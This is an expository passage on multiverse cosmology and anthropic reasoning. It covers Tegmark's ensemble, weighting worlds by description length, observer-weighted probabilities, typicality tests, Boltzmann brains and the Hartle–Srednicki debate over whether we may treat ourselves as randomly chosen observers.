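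### Tegmark's postulate and the three dimensions of space

Tegmark wanted his unlimited ensemble to make predictions. *Is "the theory of everything" merely the ultimate ensemble theory?* has a single postulate, that everything that exists mathematically also exists physically. A structure exists mathematically if nobody could prove both a statement and its negation from its axioms. It exists physically if any observers it contains would perceive themselves as living in a real world. Tegmark adopted the postulate partly to dispose of Wheeler's question about why the world obeys these equations and not others. The same question arises for constants, for example why the proton is about 1,836 times as heavy as the electron and not 1,996.

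Tegmark derives probabilities from our ignorance about which observers we are. For example, a pendulum's period depends on its length and on the local strength of gravity, which we know only approximately. Tegmark treats this as uncertainty about where in spacetime we are. Quantum mechanics adds uncertainty about which branch of the wave function we are in, and his ensemble adds uncertainty about which mathematical structure we are in. To predict an experiment, we would take all the structures that fit our observations so far, work out what each implies, and combine the results into one probability distribution. Physicists already do something similar when they calculate with a range of values for an imperfectly measured constant.

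Tegmark's theory predicts that the structure we live in should be the most generic one that fits our observations, and that our observations should be the most generic ones that fit our existence. "Generic" has no exact meaning without a measure, but Tegmark thinks the number of dimensions of space tests the second prediction even without one. Mathematics allows spaces with any number of dimensions, so three is a very special case. If observers could live in spaces with more, the fact that we live in three would rule the theory out.

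Tegmark argues that observers could exist only in a universe with three dimensions of space and one of time. In a space of n dimensions, gravity and the electrical force weaken with distance r as 1/r^(n−1), which in three dimensions is the inverse-square law. In four or more dimensions, the forces change so steeply with distance that neither atoms nor planetary orbits would be stable. With fewer than three, he thinks space would be too simple for observers, partly because general relativity would then give no gravitational attraction between bodies. He also argues that if there were no dimension of time, or more than one, the equations of physics would take a form that prevented observers from predicting events from measurements of their surroundings, so they would have no use for their intelligence. The argument assumes that observers need atoms and predictability.

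Even if this kind of argument succeeds, it can't rule out disorder. Selection removes the four-dimensional spaces because nobody lives in them, but worlds that become disorderly tomorrow have observers in them today. Parfit (1998), in *Why anything?*, points out more generally that many worlds can explain only those features of ours that we were bound to observe. Life does not seem to require laws that are very simple or without exceptions, and among possible worlds with life, many more have complicated laws or lapses of law. If every world exists, we shouldn't expect our laws to be very simple or to hold without exception. Tegmark says that any fine-tuning that observers clearly don't need would immediately rule out his theory. The reliability of our laws appears to be an example, unless the measure makes reliable laws typical.

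### Equal weights on an infinite list

An ensemble of all structures cannot weight them equally because, as Schmidhuber objected, infinitely many structures cannot share a total weight of 1 equally. The same problem affects likelihoods. Page's *Cosmological Ontology and Epistemology* (2014) compares theory-building to a contest in which each theory has a total probability of 1 to divide among all the observations it allows. If all possible observations exist equally, as in Page's example of modal realism, the theory gives each one a likelihood of 1/∞, which is zero.

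The proportion of an infinite list that has some property can depend on the order of the list. Among the first million whole numbers about 8 percent are prime, and the share falls towards zero as we count further. But if we reorder the same numbers so that primes alternate with non-primes, about half of any long stretch from the start is prime. Possible worlds have no natural order, so we can't find proportions among them by counting through a list.

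The coin-toss measure on bit strings avoids this difficulty. It gives every opening of n digits the weight 2^(−n), and although each infinite string has a weight of zero, the openings' weights are consistent. The measure is valid, but it predicts disorder. Treating worlds alike also causes a second problem. Pruss describes a world with one chance event, the toss of a loaded coin that lands heads with probability 2/3. Only two worlds match the past and the laws, one with heads and one with tails. If both are real and we might equally well be in either, the probability of heads should be 1/2, which contradicts the laws. Even a modal realist who never worried about induction would therefore need to give the two worlds unequal weights.

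### Weighting by description length

The usual remedy is to weight each world by 2^(−l), where l is its description length in bits. Schmidhuber considers an observer who could be in any of several universes. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the observer is in a particular universe is proportional to that universe's prior, and on his assumptions the prior is immensely larger for universes that a short program can generate.

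Suppose the program that prints zeros forever is 20 bits long. A program that prints 100 zeros and then changes must also contain the number 100, which takes 13 bits in a simple code that marks where the number ends, so it is at least 33 bits long. After 100 zeros, the unbroken string has a weight of 2^(−20), and a break at the next digit has a weight of at most 2^(−33), which is 8,192 times smaller. The probability that the next digit is another zero is then at least 8,192/8,193, or about 99.99 percent, compared with one half under equal weights.

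The string could continue in infinitely many ways after a break, but together they do not outweigh the single orderly string, because each needs its own description. If k arbitrary digits follow the break, the program needs k extra bits, which divides its weight by 2^k. Since there are 2^k such continuations, their total weight is still 2^(−33), however large k becomes. The string could also break at any later point, but the later the break, the more bits the program needs to record where it comes. With the same code, all the breaks still to come have only about one percent of the weight of the unbroken string. An apple that flies sideways tomorrow is likewise improbable because a program for that world has to specify the exception as well as the laws.

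We can also reach this weighting by tossing coins. If we toss a coin for each digit of a world's history, every history gets equal weight and we have no basis for induction. If we instead toss a coin for each digit of a program and then run the program, Schmidhuber's theorems give almost exactly the weighting by description length. Both procedures can look impartial, so we can't choose between them on impartiality alone.

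### What the weighting costs

The claim that every world exists does not determine the worlds' weights, as Page's family of ensemble theories illustrated, so the weighting is a separate law about the ensemble. Tegmark's hope of a theory with no free choices therefore fails. The physicist Alexander Vilenkin has asked who determines the weights, and has pointed out that a weighting seems to be an additional mathematical structure, although the ensemble was supposed to include all such structures already.

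There are also several weightings, with different consequences. Schmidhuber prefers one that also favours universes a computer can generate quickly. From this "speed prior" he derives limits on how long the universe is likely to last, such as a chance of at most 1 in 1,024 that it will reach 1,024 times its present age. He also concludes that seemingly random events such as radioactive decay must follow an undiscovered pattern. The existence claim implies neither conclusion. A sufficiently odd programming language, like Neth's "gruesome" machines, could make disorder the more likely outcome.

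Weighting worlds by the length of their descriptions suits some ensembles better than others. Only countably many worlds have a finite description, because there are only countably many finite programs. Lewis's worlds number at least beth-two, so nearly all of them would have no weight. The weighting also doesn't specify where we are inside a world, so Hutter adds the length of the description needed to locate the observer.

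Perhaps the most serious problem is that the ensemble contributes nothing to the result. Someone who believes in a single universe, and uses 2^(−l) as the prior probability that a given world is the real one, will calculate the same probability of 8,192/8,193 for the next zero. All the order in the prediction comes from the preference for short descriptions, which works equally well whether or not the other worlds exist.

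### Rules that do not mention observers

Selection principles in cosmology pick out worlds in which observers can live. Some philosophers have looked for a deeper rule that would determine what exists without reference to observers. Robert Nozick discussed a principle of fecundity, according to which all logically acceptable worlds exist. It was attractive partly because it might explain itself. If every possibility obtains, and the principle's truth is one of those possibilities, then the principle is true.

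Parfit's two-part essay in the London Review of Books treats fecundity as one of several such rules. He thinks the All Worlds Hypothesis, his name for the claim that every possible world exists, leaves less to explain than most of its rivals. If exactly 58 worlds existed, we would want to know why there were 58, but no such question arises if all of them exist. Asking why our world is this one would then be like asking why 9 is 9. In his view, only a reality in which nothing existed would be less puzzling. He concedes that the hypothesis is still somewhat arbitrary, because there may be no sharp line between possible and impossible worlds and there is a choice between different kinds of infinity.

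Parfit uses "Selector" to mean a feature of one way reality could be that explains why reality is that way. If all worlds exist because this is the fullest way for reality to be, fullness is the Selector. If reality is as it is because that is best, goodness is the Selector. Parfit traces this second view to Plato and rejects it because there is so much apparently pointless suffering. Simplicity can't be the only Selector for the whole of reality, since the simplest reality would contain nothing.

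Simplicity might still be one of several Selectors, and Parfit thinks we can judge some possibilities to be intrinsically likelier than others. He compares a lifeless universe of spherical iron stars with one whose stars are shaped like Queen Victoria or Cary Grant and move in the patterns of a minuet. The first is surely likelier, although we know that neither is real. If physicists find that our world has very simple laws that always hold, he says, we would have some reason to think that being law-governed and having simple laws are both partial Selectors. That would be a reason to reject the All Worlds Hypothesis, which gives no preference to such worlds.

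This leaves unexplained why this Selector rules. Parfit thinks a Selector can't explain why it rules by applying to itself, as Nozick had hoped, because it can't determine anything unless it already rules. He concludes that any chain of such explanations ends with a highest Selector that merely happens to rule. He still regards this as progress. There are countless ways for reality to be but few plausible Selectors, so it is less surprising if a Selector rules for no reason than if reality just happens to be as full, or as orderly, as it could be.

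A law that weights worlds by simplicity could likewise be an unexplained rule that explains a great deal. But Parfit does not think evidence for such a rule would show that other worlds exist. He says that if our world is as it is because its laws are simple, it may be the only one, or there may be others with the same or related features.

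## The steps from an ensemble to a prediction

Most cosmologists work with ensembles in which the laws have the same form everywhere and only the constants differ, which are more modest than Lewis's or Tegmark's. Knowing even such an ensemble does not tell us which values to expect. Aguirre lists seven ingredients of a sound prediction: an ensemble, the parameters that vary across it, a measure, a way to compute the measure, a choice of which objects to condition on, a count of those objects per unit of the measure, and the assumption that we are a random one of them.

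### The ensemble, its parameters and its measure

Given an ensemble, we need a list of the parameters that can differ between universes. In *Dimensionless constants, cosmology and other dark matters*, Tegmark, Aguirre and colleagues (2005) count 31 parameters that current physics needs, 26 from the Standard Model and 5 from cosmology. They expect that better observations may add as many as six more. A prediction depends on which parameters vary and on whether they vary independently.

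Next we need a measure, which gives each universe a weight. Suppose an ensemble contains 90 universes of type A and 10 of type B, and some constant has a different value in each type. If every universe has the same weight, the probability of the type B value is 10 percent. But suppose each type B universe is twenty times as large as a type A universe. We could divide each type B universe into twenty pieces and count every piece as a universe, which would give 200 of type B and 90 of type A. With equal weights, the probability of the type B value would then be 69 percent, although the ensemble hasn't changed.

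Weighting by volume gives 69 percent wherever we draw the boundaries. But universes expand, so the weights would depend on when we measure the volumes. Aguirre also considers counting something that lasts, such as baryons, the family of particles that includes protons and neutrons. Counting baryons gives no weight to universes without them.

After choosing a measure, we still have to compute it. Aguirre and Tegmark, in *Multiple universes, cosmic coincidences, and other dark matters*, list four quantities we might calculate if eternal inflation and the string landscape are both real. These are the number of low-energy states with given constants, the number of those states that inflation turns into universes, the volume of those universes, and the number of baryons in them. Each is harder to calculate than the one before and can differ from it enormously. For example, the landscape might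 contain far more states with one value of a constant than with another, while inflation mostly produced universes with the second value. If the ensemble is infinite, we also have to compare infinite quantities.

### What to condition on

Conditioning on a fact means discarding every part of the ensemble where the fact is false and recalculating the probabilities for the rest. Aguirre and Tegmark distinguish three approaches that differ in how much they condition on.

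The bottom-up approach adds no conditions and predicts that we will observe whatever is common according to the measure. But we are not much like random universes, volumes or baryons. The average density of space is about 10^-29 grams per cubic centimetre, whereas we live where it is about 1 gram per cubic centimetre. Treating us as a random point in space would therefore lead us to reject a correct cosmology. Aguirre and Tegmark conclude that this approach has the most power to rule out theories but may rule out the true one.

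At the other extreme, the top-down approach conditions on everything we have measured so far to predict what we will measure next. Hawking and Hertog (2006), in *Populating the Landscape*, favour a version in which physicists trace the possible histories of the universe backwards from the present and look for future observations with a probability near one. Laboratory scientists similarly take their apparatus as given and predict only what it will do. But a theory can pass a top-down test even if universes like ours are extremely rare in it, and it cannot explain anything we have conditioned on.

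Whether a physicist rejects a theory can also depend on when the data arrived. Aguirre imagines a theory in which the cosmological constant is almost always much larger than ours and the mass of the dark matter particle is almost certainly above 1,000 GeV (1 GeV is a billion electronvolts). A top-down physicist accepts our small cosmological constant as given, but rejects the theory when an experiment finds a mass of 1 GeV. If the same physicist had considered the theory in 1997, before astronomers had measured the cosmological constant, they would have treated its small value as a failed prediction and rejected the theory once it was measured. Someone who invents the theory next week, without knowing this history, will take both values as given and keep it.

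The order of measurements matters in the top-down approach because we never penalize a theory for assigning a low probability to the data we condition on. If we instead multiplied the likelihoods of all the data, the product would be the same whichever measurement came first.

The anthropic approach lies between these extremes. It conditions on the existence of an observer, which gives us a reason to ignore empty space but keeps inhabited universes that differ from ours. But we have to decide what an observer is. Aguirre and Tegmark point out that if any living thing counts, we can predict the cosmological constant, but we must also predict that we are most likely insects or bacteria. If we count inhabitants of galaxies, the prediction depends on how massive a galaxy has to be to count, and nobody knows whether observers need galaxies.

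Aguirre argues that we cannot solve this problem by assuming that life requires constants almost exactly like ours, because the argument would then be circular. It would replace observers with "a universe just like ours", and so predict that the universe we observe resembles itself. If the assumption were true, observations could not help us choose between theories, since every theory that allows our universe would make the same prediction. The assumption also appears to be false, because calculations that use galaxies or stars as stand-ins for observers suggest that the hospitable range of the parameters is much wider than the range our measurements allow.

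Azhar and Butterfield state in *Confirming a Multiverse Theory* that the quantity we want to predict must be correlated with what we condition on, because otherwise the conditioning doesn't affect the prediction. But if the correlation is perfect, the argument is circular. When we don't know how the constants affect life, we can't be sure that the correlation meets both requirements.

Garriga and Vilenkin (2007), in *Prediction and explanation in the multiverse*, reply that the right class is less vague than it seems. Ideally, it contains all observers with exactly the same information. When they perform an experiment, the class divides into groups that see different results, and the relative sizes of the groups give the probabilities. In practice, we can use a wider class by ignoring information with no known connection to the result. This gives a clear rule for predicting new data but,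 like the top-down approach, it can't explain what the observers already know.

The choice between these approaches can change what we expect an experiment to find. The universe contains about five times as much dark matter as ordinary matter, and nobody knows what dark matter is. Aguirre and Tegmark suppose that there are several kinds, whose densities vary independently across the ensemble over many orders of magnitude. Reasoning from the bottom up, we should expect a single kind to dominate, because two similar densities would be a coincidence. By their rough estimate, if there were five kinds and each density could fall anywhere in a range of 20 orders of magnitude, an average of only 0.2 of the other four would have a density close to that of the densest.

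If we condition on the total amount of dark matter, we may instead expect comparable amounts of each kind. Suppose there are two kinds and that, for each, the weight of a density is proportional to the density itself. The probability of a particular division of the total is then proportional to the product of the two densities, which is largest when they are equal. Other weights favor other divisions, and some would again let one kind dominate.

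### Multiplying the weight by the observer count

The anthropic approach leads to a simple formula. Write α for the value of a parameter, W(α) for the weight of universes with that value, and N(α) for the observer count, the number of observers per unit of whatever we are weighting. Then

P(α) ∝ W(α) × N(α)

where P(α) is the probability that a random observer finds the value α, and the sign ∝ means "is proportional to". In the example, the weights are 90 and 10 and the observer counts are 1 and 100:

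Type A: 90 × 1 = 90

Type B: 10 × 100 = 1,000

Type B therefore has 1,000 of the 1,090 observers, or about 92 percent, although it has only 10 percent of the universes.

The formula also makes the choice of measure less important. If we weight by volume, the weights become 90 and 200. Each type B universe has 100 observers in twenty units of volume, or 5 per unit, and 200 × 5 is again 1,000. Aguirre notes that any measure should give the same answer once we condition on observers, provided we can calculate the observer count consistently. The calculation breaks down if observers can exist where the thing we weight by does not, for example if we weight by baryons and observers don't need them.

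Both factors matter. Tegmark and colleagues warn that ignoring the observer count can reverse the verdict on a theory, and that an anthropic argument that ignores the weights is just as unsound. They apply the formula to axions, hypothetical particles that could make up the dark matter, because this is a rare case in which physicists can calculate both factors. If the axion field took on its random initial values early enough, before or during inflation, its density in each region depends on an angle θ that is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 180 degrees:

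density = maximum density × sin²(θ/2)

Suppose the maximum is a million times the density we observe. A density as low as ours then requires an angle below about 0.11 degrees, which occurs in only one region in about 1,570. The theory therefore looks refuted if we consider all regions, whether or not they could contain observers. Tegmark and colleagues calculated how the density affects the formation of galaxies and the stability of solar systems. When they restricted the distribution to stable solar systems, it arguably peaked near the density we observe.

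In that case, the varying parameters do not affect biochemistry, but for most constants, counting observers requires assumptions about what life needs, and these can determine the result. Sandora (2019), in *Multiverse Predictions for Habitability*, first tried the simplest assumption, that the number of observers is proportional to the number of stars. Stronger gravity makes stars smaller, so the same material forms more of them. If the strength of gravity is expressed as the ratio of the proton's mass to the Planck mass, a basic unit in theories of gravity, the number of stars grows as the cube of that ratio. Sandora estimated that gravity could be about 134 times stronger before stars burned out too quickly for life to evolve.

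If every factor of ten in the strength of gravity has equal weight, the proportion of observers who find gravity as weak as ours is (1/134)³, or about 4 in 10 million. If equal intervals of strength have equal weight, it is (1/134)⁴, or about 3 in a billion. The choice of weights changes the answer more than a hundredfold, but either way we would be very unusual. Sandora concludes that if the ensemble exists, not all stars can be equally habitable.

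*Multiverse Predictions for Habitability* (Sandora, 2025), the tenth paper in the same series, divides the observer count into protons per universe, stars per proton and observers per star. It tests 34,074 combinations of assumptions about life, such as that life needs photosynthesis or that it needs a large moon. For every combination, Sandora calculates the probability of each of nine observed quantities and records the lowest. The median of these lowest probabilities is 7 in a million. Only 14 percent of the combinations have a lowest probability above 0.01, and 1.4 percent have one above 0.1.

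The results also depend on astrophysical details. Under one combination of assumptions, three of the probabilities are between 0.001 and 0.002, but all three rise above 0.2 when Sandora allows the efficiency of star formation to vary with the constants. Sandora treats the combinations that fail as predictions, because it would count against the ensemble if biologists found that life has those requirements. But 1.4 percent of the 34,074 combinations pass, which is more than 470, so a defender of the ensemble can choose among them until biologists settle what life requires.

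The formula gives probabilities for a randomly chosen observer. To apply them to ourselves, we need the last of Aguirre's ingredients, the disputed assumption that we can treat ourselves as such an observer.

### How improbable is too improbable

On Weinstein's version of the weak principle, we can reject a theory only if the values we observe occur nowhere in its ensemble. Aguirre compares this to testing whether a coin is fair by looking only for impossible results. A fair coin has a probability of about 1 in 10^3010 of landing heads ten thousand times in a row. Because that result is possible, we could not reject the theory that the coin is fair, and we would not even have a reason to prefer the theory that it nearly always lands heads.

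We therefore need to decide which improbable results count against a theory. A low probability is not enough, because when there are many possible results, each may be improbable. Page proposes a score called typicality, which is the probability that a random observation from the ensemble would be at least as extreme as ours. To measure how extreme a value is, we arrange the possible values in order and add up the weight on each side of it, including its own weight in both totals. The value is more extreme when the smaller of the two totals is lower.

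In Page's example, a parameter can be −1, 0 or +1, with weights of 0.20, 0.35 and 0.45. Each value has two totals, the weight at or below it and the weight at or above it. The smaller of the two is 0.20 for −1, 0.55 for 0 and 0.45 for +1. A value's typicality is the combined weight of all values whose smaller total is no larger than its own. This gives 0.20 for −1, 0.20 + 0.45 = 0.65 for +1, and 1 for 0, the least extreme value. For a quantity that varies continuously, typicality is twice the smaller total.

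In the simplest use of the score, a typicality below 0.01 rules out a theory at the 99 percent confidence level. In the ensemble of 100 universes, an observer who expected to be typical of all observers and found that their universe was type A would have a typicality of about 0.08, which is not low enough to reject the theory.

Several parameters give several scores, and Page admits that combining the parameters in different ways can give different results. In *Typicality Defended*, Page (2007) acknowledges that the technical definition has some problems and relies on the looser idea that an observation is atypical if a random selection would be unlikely to pick it.

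Typicality can also mislead when we compare theories. *Testing the Multiverse* (2017) contains the objection that such tests ignore priors, and that being near the peak of a distribution favours a theory only if its competitors have similar priors and similarly wide distributions. Suppose two theories predict a constant with bell curves. The first is centred exactly on our value and has a standard deviation of 100 units. The second is centred one unit away and has a standard deviation of 1. Our typicality is 1 on the first theory and about 0.32 on the second. Yet the second gives about 60 times as much probability to a small interval around our value, so with equal priors we should strongly prefer it.

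Page suggested using typicality instead of the likelihood in Bayes' theorem. In this example, that would favour the wrong theory by about three to one. He suggested it because the probability density at a point depends on how we express the quantity. The density for the Hubble constant, the rate of cosmic expansion, differs from the density for its square. But the conversion factor is the same for both theories, so it cancels in the ratio of their densities. Typicality is therefore more useful for judging a theory that has no rivals than for choosing between two theories.

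Whatever score we use, we have only one data point for each constant. We can toss a suspicious coin again, but measuring a constant more precisely only tells us more about the same value in the same universe. If a theory gives our value a typicality of 0.02, repeating the measurement can't lower that to 0.0004, as a second independent result could, or show that we were merely unlucky. Another constant can provide a further test if it varies independently, but Aguirre observes that surprisingly few parameters seem to describe our universe, and once we have used them all, we can't reduce the remaining doubt.

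### What a failed prediction counts against

A failed prediction does not show which ingredient was wrong, so Mark Srednicki and James Hartle propose testing the ingredients together as a "framework". Butterfield (2026), in *The Multiverse*, describes a framework as a theory, including its measure, combined with a choice of what to condition on and an assumption about how typical we are. Bayes' theorem then gives a posterior probability for the whole framework.

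Suppose we find ourselves in a type B universe. The probability of this was 92 percent under a framework that treats us as random observers, and 10 percent under one that treats us as living in a random universe. The evidence favours the first framework by about nine to one, but both assume the same ensemble, so we have learned nothing about whether the ensemble exists.

Azhar's work on dark matter shows how much the other ingredients can affect the result. In *Prediction and typicality in multiverse cosmology* (2015), the same top-down conditioning leads to incompatible predictions about how many kinds of dark matter dominate, depending on how typical we assume we are. In *Spectra of conditionalization and typicality in the multiverse* (2016), different combinations of conditioning and typicality lead to the same prediction, so discovering how many kinds dominate would not single out one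 framework. Both papers use simplified models that assume a known probability distribution, which a real theory would first have to supply.

### Varying one parameter

Physicists currently have to take shortcuts to make a prediction. Some hope that the measure favours certain values so strongly that the observer count hardly matters. But two measures can favour different values just as strongly, so these physicists need a good reason to choose one measure.

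The most common shortcut, which Aguirre associates mainly with Vilenkin and collaborators, is to let only one parameter vary. They fix the others at their observed values, choose a stand-in for observers, such as galaxies, and calculate how its abundance changes with the parameter. They usually assume that the weights are equal, or follow a simple pattern, over the small range in which observers are common. The argument for this assumption is that a peak in the weights within that range would require a law containing a number about as large as the observed value, and such a law would be a better explanation than the anthropic one.

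Aguirre considers this reasoning respectable, and cleanest when applied to the cosmological constant, but sees several dangers. Changing a parameter usually changes what galaxies are like as well as how many there are, so the number of galaxies may no longer be a good guide to the number of observers. A large change can also have the opposite effect to a small one. Neutrinos slightly heavier than ours would hinder galaxy formation, but neutrinos heavier than about 100 electronvolts would act as dark matter and help matter clump.

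A change in one parameter can also offset a change in another. A larger cosmological constant ends galaxy formation earlier, but if the early universe is more uneven, galaxies can form before then. If the ratio of photons to baryons also varies, observers might exist in universes whose cosmological constant is 10^17 times ours.

Strange universes with very few observers each could together contain most observers if there were enough of them. Suppose we add to the ensemble of 100 universes a million of type C, one in a hundred of which has a single observer. These would add 10,000 observers, and type B's share would fall from 92 percent to about 9 percent. Nothing in a prediction based only on types A and B would reveal this.

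Aguirre knew of nobody who had come close to completing the full calculation. Butterfield still considers the framework method "fiendishly difficult" to apply beyond toy models.

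## Whether we may reason as randomly chosen observers

The typicality assumption is that we may reason as if we were picked at random from some class of observers. Its one famous success is refuting an ensemble theory that Ludwig Boltzmann proposed in the 1890s, which would otherwise be very hard to refute.

### Boltzmann's fluctuation

Under the second law of thermodynamics, the entropy, or disorder, of a closed system never falls. Boltzmann had explained this as a matter of overwhelming probability. A gas has far more disordered arrangements than ordered ones, so random motion almost always takes it from order to disorder. But a universe that had existed for ever should then have reached a uniform temperature long ago, and ours still has hot stars and cold planets. Boltzmann's critic Ernst Zermelo raised another difficulty. Henri Poincaré had proved that a closed system eventually returns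 almost exactly to its earlier states, so its entropy cannot keep rising for ever.

One of Boltzmann's answers, which he credited to an assistant, Dr. Schuetz, was that the universe as a whole is already in equilibrium and dead. Given enough space and time, chance fluctuations will still produce ordered regions the size of our galaxy, and living beings can exist only in such regions. Carroll (2017), in *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad*, describes this as arguably the first use of the anthropic principle in modern science.

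In 1931 the astronomer Arthur Eddington found the flaw in it. In suitable units, the probability of a fluctuation that lowers the entropy by ΔS is

P(ΔS) ∝ e^(−ΔS)

so small fluctuations are enormously more common than large ones. If one kind lowers the entropy by 100 units and another by 200, the smaller kind is about 3 × 10^43 times as common, and the real numbers are far larger than these. Observers do not need a whole galaxy. Eddington concluded that a universe containing mathematical physicists should be as disorganized as their existence allows. The physicist Richard Feynman gave his students a prediction that follows from this. If our order were a fluctuation, we should find disorder whenever we looked at a part of the world we had not seen before. Astronomers who look further out find more stars and galaxies.

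This refutation needs the typicality assumption. In an eternal universe, a fluctuation as large as everything we can see will also happen eventually, and its inhabitants will see what we see. Boltzmann's hypothesis therefore predicts that someone makes our observations. We reject it because such observers would be a vanishingly small minority, and we assume that we do not belong to such a minority.

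### Boltzmann brains

In 2004 the physicists Andreas Albrecht and Lorenzo Sorbo took Eddington's argument to its limit. If the smallest fluctuations are the most common, most observers in Boltzmann's universe would have only the parts that thinking requires. They would be bare brains that form by chance, with memories of a past that never happened, and soon dissolve. Cosmologists call them Boltzmann brains, and also use the name for observers who have bodies and surroundings but formed in the same way.

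Modern cosmology may have the same problem as Boltzmann's theory. If the cosmological constant never changes, the universe will expand until little remains except extremely faint radiation, at a temperature of about 10^−33 electronvolts. Carroll estimates that such radiation would form a brain by chance at a rate of about e^(−10^66), a number so small that the choice of units makes no difference. Forming a brain with 6 × 10^23 protons and neutrons, about a gram of matter, requires the entropy to fall by roughly the brain's mass divided by the temperature, or 10^66. Page (2007), in *Observational Selection Effects in Quantum Cosmology*, thinks that brains could also appear for an instant as quantum fluctuations of empty space, at the much higher rate of about e^(−10^42).

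Carroll estimates that there are between 10^11 and 10^124 ordinary observers, those who arise through cosmic and biological history. The upper figure allows for an immense number of simulated minds. If the universe ended at about its present age, it would almost certainly contain no Boltzmann brains. But if it lasted e^(10^122) seconds, roughly the time it would take to return to an earlier state, the brains would vastly outnumber ordinary observers, even if the estimate of either number were off by a hundred powers of ten.

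Physicists disagree about whether our universe has this future. Carroll argues that a positive cosmological constant is not enough to produce the brains, and that empty space might decay into a state of lower energy before any formed. Shimon (2025), in *Disentangling the Cosmic/Comoving Duality*, proposes a description in which space keeps its size while the masses of particles grow. Brains would then become heavier and much harder to form, so ordinary observers would outnumber them. But Shimon holds that no practical measurement could distinguish this description from the usual one, and it is hard to see how the number of brains could depend on which of two equivalent descriptions we use.

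Carroll thinks we cannot rule out a universe full of Boltzmann brains by arguing that most observers in it would be such brains and we plainly are not. Our arms and legs don't settle the matter, and neither does our detection of the microwave background, the radiation left over from the Big Bang. In such a universe, nearly all observers with arms and legs who detect this radiation also formed by chance, because producing a body, a telescope and some photons takes a far smaller fluctuation than producing a Big Bang. Looking again to check that the radiation is still there doesn't help, because nearly all the observers who remember having just looked again are fluctuations too.

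Carroll's own objection is that a brain formed by chance has no reason to think that its memories match anything outside it, including its memories of all the observations and calculations that led it to its theory of the universe. Anyone who accepts a theory implying that we are such brains must therefore conclude that they have no good reason to accept it. Carroll calls such theories cognitively unstable, a term he takes from the philosopher David Albert. They could be true, but nobody could justifiably believe them, so he would give them a prior of zero or very close to it. *Realism about the external world* (2026) points out that this argument would be a powerful tool, because it could rule out cosmological models that agree with all our observations.

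Page (2017), in *Bayes Keeps Boltzmann Brains at Bay*, finds it disturbing to need a special principle for this and argues that Bayes' theorem is enough. Page takes the evidence to be the content of a present experience, and expects most Boltzmann brains to have disordered experiences. Suppose that only one in a million has an experience as coherent as ours. The likelihood of a coherent experience is then about one in a million if nearly all observers are Boltzmann brains, and close to 1 if nearly all are ordinary. With this argument we need not trust our memories, but we must treat ourselves as random picks from all observers, including those whose experiences are nothing like ours. Carroll assumes only that we are random picks from the observers who have the same data as we do.

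### The selection fallacy

Hartle and Srednicki (2007), in *Are We Typical?*, argue that we should not treat ourselves as randomly chosen observers. If someone had put the names of all observers into a hat and drawn ours, we could calculate the probability of that draw, but nobody did. Intelligent beings on Earth noticed that they existed and called themselves humans. Hartle and Srednicki call it the "selection fallacy" to calculate as though a physical process had selected us when we have no evidence of one.

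Hartle and Srednicki's main example concerns life on Jupiter. Suppose biologists give equal probability to two theories, one in which a trillion intelligent beings live in Jupiter's atmosphere and one in which nobody does. They put the number of humans at 6.57 billion. If the Jovians exist, a random intelligent being in the Solar System has a probability of about 0.0065 of being human. If they don't exist, the probability is 1. By Bayes' theorem, our being human would reduce the probability of Jovians from one half to about 0.65 percent, although nobody has looked for them.

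Hartle and Srednicki find this absurd. We have observed the number of humans but not the number of Jovians, so they argue that a theory's likelihood should be the probability it gives to the number of humans, whatever it predicts about Jupiter. They add that assuming typicality has misled people before. In 1698 Christiaan Huygens reasoned that because the Earth is one planet among others, the others probably have inhabitants and something like water. They accept that physicists may still favour theories that make us typical by giving them higher priors, but want physicists to say openly that this is a preference and not a result.

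### Red and blue cycles

Hartle and Srednicki propose their own rule, which defines the likelihood of our data as the probability that at least one group of observers, somewhere in the universe, has exactly those data. They illustrate it with a universe that passes through many cycles, each either red or blue. The colours stand for two possible values of a measurable quantity, such as the temperature of the microwave background. Each cycle has probability p of containing observers, whatever its colour, and observers see only their own cycle.

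Suppose we see red. A red cycle has no observers with probability 1 − p, so if there are n red cycles, the probability that they are all empty is (1 − p)^n. The probability that someone sees red is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose a universe has 1,000 cycles, each with probability p of containing observers, and two theories about it have equal priors. On one theory all the cycles are red, and on the other only ten are. If p is one in a million, the probability that someone sees red is about 0.001 on the all-red theory and 0.00001 on the ten-red theory, so the all-red theory has a posterior probability of about 0.99. If p is 0.9, someone almost certainly sees red on either theory, so the posterior probability stays at about one half.

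The random-observer rule gives the all-red theory a probability of 0.99 whether observers are rare or common, because in either case every observer sees red on that theory and about one in a hundred does on the ten-red theory.

The results differ when p is 0.9 because Hartle and Srednicki's rule ignores how many observers see blue. Someone who sees red would learn nothing from it, even though 99 percent of observers see blue under one of the theories. Hartle and Srednicki accept this consequence. They point out that inflation can be expected to produce large numbers of any conceivable situation, and they think we cannot use our data to distinguish between theories that are certain to contain them. A drawback is that their rule also invalidates Eddington's refutation of Boltzmann's eternal universe, because that universe is certain to contain our data somewhere.

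### Replies to Hartle and Srednicki

Page agrees that nothing selected us, but thinks we may calculate as if something had. Physicists who accept the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics already reason this way. They believe every outcome of an experiment occurs in some branch, but they still make predictions as though only one would occur.

Page mainly objects that Hartle and Srednicki replace "we observe these data" with "these data exist". The two statements have the same probability in an ordinary experiment with one outcome, but their probabilities can differ when many outcomes all occur, as with the dice in six universes. Page therefore requires the likelihoods of all possible observations to add up to 1. Without that requirement, the theory that everything exists would give every observation a likelihood of 1, and because it is also very simple, it would probably beat every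 other theory. Carter described Hartle and Srednicki's approach as a "more sterile and restrictive autocentric principle".

Page's requirement may seem to imply that the best theory is one on which nobody else observes anything, since predicting other observations lowers the likelihood of ours. Page answers that such a theory would have a high likelihood but a very low prior, because it would have to specify our observations in full detail instead of deriving them from simple laws. For the same reason, we reject the idea that other people are unreal.

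The requirement also doesn't determine how to divide the total probability of 1 among the observations. In *The Born Rule Dies* (2009), Page says a long email debate with Hartle and Srednicki convinced him that the quantum state of the universe does not by itself determine the rule for the probabilities of observations.

Bousso, Freivogel and Yang (2007), in *Boltzmann babies in the proper time measure*, argue that all experimental science relies on typicality. Suppose one theory gives an electron a one-in-a-million chance of having spin up after a certain treatment, and another gives it a one-in-a-million chance of having spin down. We run the experiment once and find spin up. Any physicist would reject the first theory. But if ten million laboratories in the universe ran the same experiment, there would be a 99.995 percent chance under the first theory that at least one of them found spin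 up. By Hartle and Srednicki's rule, our result would then give us almost no reason to prefer the second theory.

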